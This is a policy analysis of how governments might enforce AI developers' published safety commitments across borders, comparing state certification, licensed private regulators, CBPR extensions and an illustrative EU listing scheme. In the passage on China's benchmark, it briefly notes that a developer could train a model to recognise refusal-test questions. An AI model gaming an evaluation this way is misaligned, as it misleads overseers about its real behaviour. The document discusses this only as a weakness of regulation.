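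A supervisor can also depend too heavily on the companies it supervises. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could demand access, and a company that grants access voluntarily can set conditions or withdraw it. Staffing also creates dependence, because the AI Office needs people who understand how developers work, and many such people have worked for a developer or may want to later. Data protection authorities have the same staffing problem, but they can recruit from a much larger pool of privacy lawyers and security specialists.

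### An index of cross-border capacity

In November 2026 an international group of researchers and companies published a comparison of how well 24 countries are prepared to govern advanced AI. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers 22 indicators, one of which includes cross-border enforcement. For that indicator, the researchers searched public sources for six things:

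- membership of an international agreement to recognise one another's accreditation of certifiers
- an agreement with another country to cooperate on AI regulation
- a way to handle cross-border disputes or complaints about AI
- a joint investigation or other practical cooperation with another country since 2024
- a court ruling or official decision about a foreign AI provider since 2024
- a review or licensing system for AI services from abroad

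They answered yes or no to each and placed the country in one of five tiers: S, A, B, C or D. A country needs all six for the top tier, S. For tier A, it needs practical cooperation with another country, a decision about a foreign provider, and either a dispute mechanism or a review system. The researchers regard a country in either tier as having "relatively stable arrangements".

Fewer than 30% of the countries reached tier S or A for cross-border enforcement. The results for related indicators imply that seven did. Six reached those tiers for incident reporting, which a supervisor needs for detection, and more than 40% did for independent verification. The study does not combine the indicators into an overall score or rank the countries.

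The index is a useful inventory of legal arrangements but a poor measure of whether they work. Italy's January 2025 order against DeepSeek would apparently count as a decision about a foreign provider, even though DeepSeek's website stayed up. A country could also get credit for a fine it never collected. The index assesses France, Germany and Italy but not the EU, so it doesn't rate the AI Office, the main European supervisor of model developers.

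Some caution about its origins is also appropriate because the World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other companies that a foreign supervisor might one day investigate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the work with Zeng Yi of Renmin University, and the published criteria are detailed enough for others to check the ratings. But a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so countries that publish little may look less prepared than they are.

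## A transfer-style instrument for AI safety commitments

Three plans for governing AI across borders borrow methods that data protection and other fields already use. The first, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write, is one of the most detailed plans of its kind and would certify states. The other two rely on private organizations to check compliance. One would license private regulators, and the other would extend the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) to AI. None of the three was designed to hold a foreign developer to its own published safety commitments.

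### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for regulating AI, then check whether each state had adopted and could enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those states.

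The report sketches a version in which a state would have to license large data centres, the firms that train the most advanced models, and the models themselves. It suggests a threshold of 10^24 computing operations for models, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek's V3 would have needed a licence, although it falls below the Californian and European thresholds.

The proposal's most original feature is its method of enforcement. Punishing another state usually takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to others. Under this plan, a state could be required to write the trade bans into its own law before receiving a certificate. The bans would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to exempt a trading partner would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that if a major market left,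 others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

The nearest equivalent in data protection is the European Commission's finding that a country's privacy law is adequate, which also applies to a country rather than a firm. A careful developer in a badly regulated state would lose access along with the careless ones. Its published commitments would matter only if its own government enforced them. The United States might not qualify at present, because it has no federal law requiring developers to follow a safety framework, and it is hard to imagine Europe banning every product made with American AI.

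The report points to similar systems in aviation, shipping and finance. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose greatly, but aircraft also improved, so the figures do not show how much certifying states contributed. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, is a closer match. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that states will change their rules to stay off a list, although the report says it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined.

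No treaty would be necessary. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could begin alone. The full report recommended that governments agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Several AI summits have taken place since, but governments have not created the organisation.

### Licensing private regulators

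*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set goals and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules for the developer, monitor it and fine it. A regulator that failed to achieve the government's goals could lose its licence.

The main example is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would decide which companies qualified, using a general test such as high confidence that the model does not make such weapons easier to produce. The experts would refine the test as they learned more.

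The plan also works across borders without requiring countries to agree on standards. In another example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for bias. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the one that relies on human juries, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that examine only training data. A company that hires the jury-based regulator can sell in Canada and the Emirates but needs a second regulator for Japan.

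The developer would choose and pay its regulator, so the plan has the same conflict of interest that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and discuss the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They propose that the government measure results and punish lax regulators. That could work for self-driving cars, because a government can count accidents, but much less well for biological weapons, because years without an attack would not show that a regulator had done its job. The plan also needs enough developers to support several competing regulators, but only one or two dozen companies build the most advanced models.

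Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market. He and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names it as one of its largest inspirations.

California has since passed a law that resembles part of the plan. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the rules for designating and suspending these verification organisations. A second law, signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

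The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) omits the most important part of Hadfield and Clark's plan, the requirement that developers hire a verification organisation. A developer that does hire one may pay it at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from the model, the court may consider the audit but need not accept its conclusions, so a foreign developer loses little by ignoring the scheme.

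### Extending the Cross-Border Privacy Rules

The third proposal would use an existing system. *Global CBPRs* (Baker, 2026), a post on the Global CBPR Forum's website, suggests adding optional AI sections to the privacy certificate. These would cover the origin of training data, transparency, security throughout a system's life, and remedies for people affected by automated decisions.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide whom to lend to in several member countries. An accountability agent, the system's name for a certification body, would examine the bank's basic controls once for both privacy and AI. Regulators in the other countries could then rely on its findings instead of repeating the work. In *Cross-Border Industry Self-Regulation*, BBB National Programs also says it wants governments to formally recognise self-regulatory programmes. It is an American provider of such services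 and has an interest in their growth.

Baker's post is one contributor's suggestion, and the forum does not appear to have adopted it. The closest practical step is a plan by Dubai's financial centre to add the relevant CBPR requirements, which are due to take effect in April 2027, to its own certification framework for AI systems.

The proposal is the easiest of the three to put into practice, but it deals with harm to people whose data a system uses and would not require a developer to test whether a model could help with biological weapons or to hold back a dangerous model. The AI certificate would also inherit the CBPR system's small membership and its conflict of interest.

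| Proposal | Who certifies whom | What outsiders lose | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | An international body certifies states | Export markets for AI products, and possibly access to chips | Governments have not created it |
| Regulatory markets | Governments license private regulators, which oversee developers | The right to operate in the country | A voluntary version in California |
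| AI sections in the CBPR system | Accountability agents certify companies | Easier recognition in member countries | A related plan in Dubai's financial centre |

### An illustrative instrument

The instrument below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government has proposed it in this form. It combines the parts of the data protection schemes that were best designed or worked best in practice.

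Suppose the EU passed a law with these five rules for developers of the most advanced models:

1. The developer files a safety framework with the supervisor. Each clause states an act, a deadline or a measurable limit, and the evidence the developer will keep. Breaking a filed clause is an offence in itself. The developer may change a clause after 90 days' notice, but the old clause continues to apply to models it has already released.
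2. The developer names a liable local party, as a corporate group does under binding corporate rules. This can be a European company in its own group or a bank that guarantees its fines. If the supervisor has good reason to suspect a breach, the developer must prove that it kept the promise.
3. The supervisor assigns an outside assessor and pays it from a fund to which all developers contribute. A second assessor repeats a random part of the work, as in the Gujarat trial.
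4. The supervisor enters the developer and its approved models on a public list, similar to the list for the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.
5. Cloud companies, businesses and public bodies in the EU may use advanced models only from listed developers. Private individuals may use whatever they like.

The fifth rule gives the developer its reason to join. It does the same job as the GDPR's ban on transfers.

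Suppose the developer in Singapore promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to break into computer networks, and that it will withhold any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts. In March it releases a model, and the assessor finds no test result. The supervisor gives the developer 14 days to produce one. The developer cannot, so the supervisor collects a fine from the bank that guaranteed payment and removes the new model from the list. It can do both without help from a court in Singapore. A software firm in Milan whose product uses the model gets 30 days to switch back to the previous version, which remains on the list.

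Such a scheme would have to avoid two common failures that Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn of in *AI Certification*. In the first, a company displays the certificate without following the practices it certifies. TRUSTe made this more likely when it skipped its annual checks. The assigned assessor is meant to prevent it. In the second, companies follow the programme but it does not achieve its goal. A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model because it had promised too little.

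### A US laboratory with European customers

OpenAI would probably join. It has many paying customers in Europe, and it already has to give the AI Office a safety framework because it signed the EU's code of practice. It could name a European company in its group as the liable party, and the supervisor could collect fines there.

The assessor could also work inside the company in California if OpenAI consented. OpenAI has already pledged to accept embedded evaluators, so it would mainly have to let the supervisor choose them and receive their reports. The American government could still restrict what the assessor passes to a foreign authority, particularly about a model that is good at hacking.

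The supervisor might find its main sanction, removing a company from the list, too severe to use. If European hospitals and banks depended on OpenAI's models, removal would harm them at once, and OpenAI would know that the supervisor was reluctant to do it. Refusing to list OpenAI's next model would be a more believable threat, since customers could keep using the current one. The delay would still cost OpenAI sales if Anthropic or Google released a rival model in the meantime.

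### A Chinese developer that sells access online

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen has no office in Europe, keeps its model on its own servers and sells access through a website. A bank in Frankfurt could guarantee payment of the developer's fines, so the developer would not need to set up a subsidiary, but the bank would charge for the risk.

Whether the developer joins depends largely on how much profit it makes from European businesses. Suppose its worldwide turnover is €1 billion and the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €30 million. If the bank charges 2% a year for its guarantee and the developer's share of the assessment fund is €1 million a year, membership costs €1.6 million a year. A developer that makes €10 million in annual profit from European businesses would pay this, but one that makes €1 million would leave the market to its competitors.

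DeepSeek's dealings with South Korea and Italy suggest the same, but the illustrative instrument would require considerably more than a warning below a chat window.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if the developer joined. The assessor could test the finished model from Europe, but would need the developer's internal records to find out what tests the developer had run before release. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement authorities without official approval. A private assessor is not such an authority, but it would report to one. The developer might therefore be unable to keep its promise to give the assessor access, just as American companies could not promise to protect data from their own intelligence agencies.

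If the developer stayed out, European businesses would have to stop using its model, while private users could still subscribe on its website. The instrument would keep companies and public bodies from relying on an unchecked model, but it would not stop a criminal in Milan from using one.

### An open-weight release from a firm with no local presence

Suppose a small firm in another country publishes the weights of an advanced model and earns nothing from Europe. It has little reason to file a framework, pay an assessor or find a guarantor. It may even prefer to stay off the list, since joining would expose it to fines it can otherwise ignore.

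The instrument could still affect European companies that want to offer the model. Under the fifth rule, Microsoft and Amazon could not have hosted DeepSeek's R1 for European businesses until the model was on the list. The law could let a host apply in the developer's place. The host would pay for the assessment and accept liability for the service it sold, and the assessor could test the model without the developer's help.

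This would hold the host, but not the developer, to its own promises. Nobody would have checked the model before the developer published it, and if the assessor then found that it gave expert help with a biological weapon, copies would already be circulating. Hadfield and Clark concede that their plan has the same weakness, and that governments will struggle to regulate people who misuse published weights.

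| Part of an enforceable promise | US laboratory | Chinese developer selling access | Open-weight firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific promise | Yes | Yes, if it joins | Probably none |
| Reason to make it | Large European sales | Depends on sales to European businesses | Very weak |
| Legal hook | Covers the developer | Covers its business customers, and the developer if it joins | Covers hosts and business users |
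| Way of checking | Good, unless the US government restricts access | Good for the finished model, poor for internal records | Good, but only after release |
| Sanction | Fines and refusal to list new models | Fines from the guarantee and loss of business customers | Cannot recall copies |

### Differences between personal data and AI models

Data transfer rules control a company at home, such as the manufacturer in Milan, before the data leave. An AI service comes from abroad, so the supervisor has to control its buyers instead. There are far more of them, and some will not know what they are buying. An Italian shop that orders an advertisement from an agency may not know which model wrote it. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with uncertified AI would raise the same problem for every supplier of every imported product. The illustrative instrument avoids part of this problem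 by covering only direct use of a model, but that also makes the instrument easier to evade through an intermediary.

Sometimes an AI service does have a European exporter. If the manufacturer pastes its employees' details into a chatbot that runs in China, it is sending personal data abroad, so the GDPR's transfer rules apply and the Garante could order the manufacturer to stop. But those rules protect the employees' data and don't cover whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities.

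AI can also do harm before anyone in Europe buys it, as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack did. A thief could also steal a model's weights then. The supervisor could require the filed framework to cover development, so that a careless test would put the developer's existing listing at risk. This would give OpenAI a reason to be careful, but would not affect a developer that did not plan to sell in Europe. Trager and colleagues' controls on chip exports could affect such a developer, because it needs the chips to train a model. Only countries that make the chips or the machines that produce them could use these controls effectively.

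Privacy schemes also hold firms to a standard that somebody else wrote, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own risk thresholds. If a supervisor enforced only those thresholds, a company with a strict one could be fined for conduct that would bring no penalty for a company with a lax one.

International standards for AI do not yet fill this gap. Hadfield and Clark examined ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for companies that use or develop AI. It requires a company to set objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, but lets the company decide what counts as fair. An auditor could therefore certify two companies with very different levels of safety.

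China has shown that a measurable standard is possible, at least for what a model says. Under its 2024 technical document for generative AI, developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first group and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. An outsider can check this easily, but a developer could train its model to recognise the questions. Agreeing on a pass mark is also much harder for loss of control than for forbidden topics.

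### Will developers promise less?

A company fined for every broken promise has a good reason to make fewer promises, or vaguer ones. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause even though no supervisor was enforcing it. The illustrative instrument might hurt the most honest companies first, because their frameworks contain the most detail.

The law could set a minimum by requiring every framework to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, name a test for each, and state the result at which the developer would withhold the model. The supervisor would reject a framework that omitted any of these. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already prescribe topics, so lawmakers would be adding tests and limits to an existing list.

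A minimum stops a developer from saying nothing, but the developer could still set a limit so high that no model would ever reach it. The supervisor would need the power to reject such a limit, and would then be deciding how much risk is acceptable, much as an ordinary regulator does. The developer would still choose many of its methods, which is useful in a field where tests go out of date quickly.

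The minimum could also become the most that anyone promises. Having two levels of standards might prevent this. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write one set of standards for compliance with the law and a more demanding set for developers that wanted to exceed it. The final law left the commission out. A European list could likewise have a basic and an advanced level, with public buyers favouring the advanced one. A developer that could no longer meet the advanced standard would drop to the basic level and lose some sales, but could stay in the market. Developers would then have some reason to promise more than the law required.

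### Would the list break trade rules?

A foreign government could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the list keeps its companies out of Europe. Trager and colleagues consider this problem in an appendix on the import bans they propose. They assume that the WTO agreements cover AI, though this is not certain. The agreements let a state restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided it does not discriminate unjustifiably or use safety as a pretext for protecting its own industry. States may also take measures they consider necessary for their essential security.

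WTO panels decide whether a restriction is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade. They also ask whether the state could reasonably have used a milder measure. Trager and colleagues think controls on AI would probably pass if they were effective and followed an internationally agreed standard.

The illustrative instrument has a weaker case because there is no such standard for the EU to follow. China could also argue that the list contributes less to safety than the EU claims, because private users may still use unlisted models and open-weight copies stay in circulation. The requirement for a liable local party is another weak point, since French developers such as Mistral meet it automatically while a developer in Shenzhen has to pay for one.

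The EU could make the list easier to defend by accepting a bank guarantee in place of a local company, applying the same tests to Mistral as to everyone else, and publishing its reasons for each refusal. Starting with public buyers would also help with China, whose bidders have no right to equal treatment in European public contracts. Even with these changes, a panel could find that the EU should have relied on testing alone.

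### Would the developer's home country retaliate?

A government can impose economic costs on the EU over the list without winning a trade case. In July 2026, American lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into two of the EU's main technology laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump announced one that month, a day after the European Commission said it would fine Google €890 million.

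The investigation falls under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs on countries whose practices unfairly burden American commerce. Trump promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said the EU's penalties on American technology companies would be reversed (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said real dialogue could take place only "during a ceasefire" (Qazinform, *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*).

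The fine concerned Google's search engine and app store, and Engadget's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* attributes it to breaches of the Digital Markets Act. Because the dispute was about competition law, a safety rule might provoke less anger. But an order that stopped European companies from buying OpenAI's next model could cost OpenAI more than a fine of that size, and Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI.

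Supporters of the instrument could point out that it would mostly bind European buyers and that American companies would join by choice. This is legally accurate but unlikely to persuade Washington, because a company that has to join or lose a large market has little choice. Having several countries adopt the same list together would help more. The United States could punish the EU for removing an American developer, but punishing the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea at once would be harder. Trager and colleagues' automatic bans have a similar advantage, since no single government has to decide to act.

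The EU could also make the scheme more acceptable by using assessors that the American government trusts. A European supervisor could accept the work of the outside auditors promised in the White House accord if it could assign them itself, read their full reports and have someone repeat part of their tests. The companies would avoid two sets of audits, and Washington would have less reason to call the scheme an attack on American business, though it could still object if the supervisor refused to list an American model.
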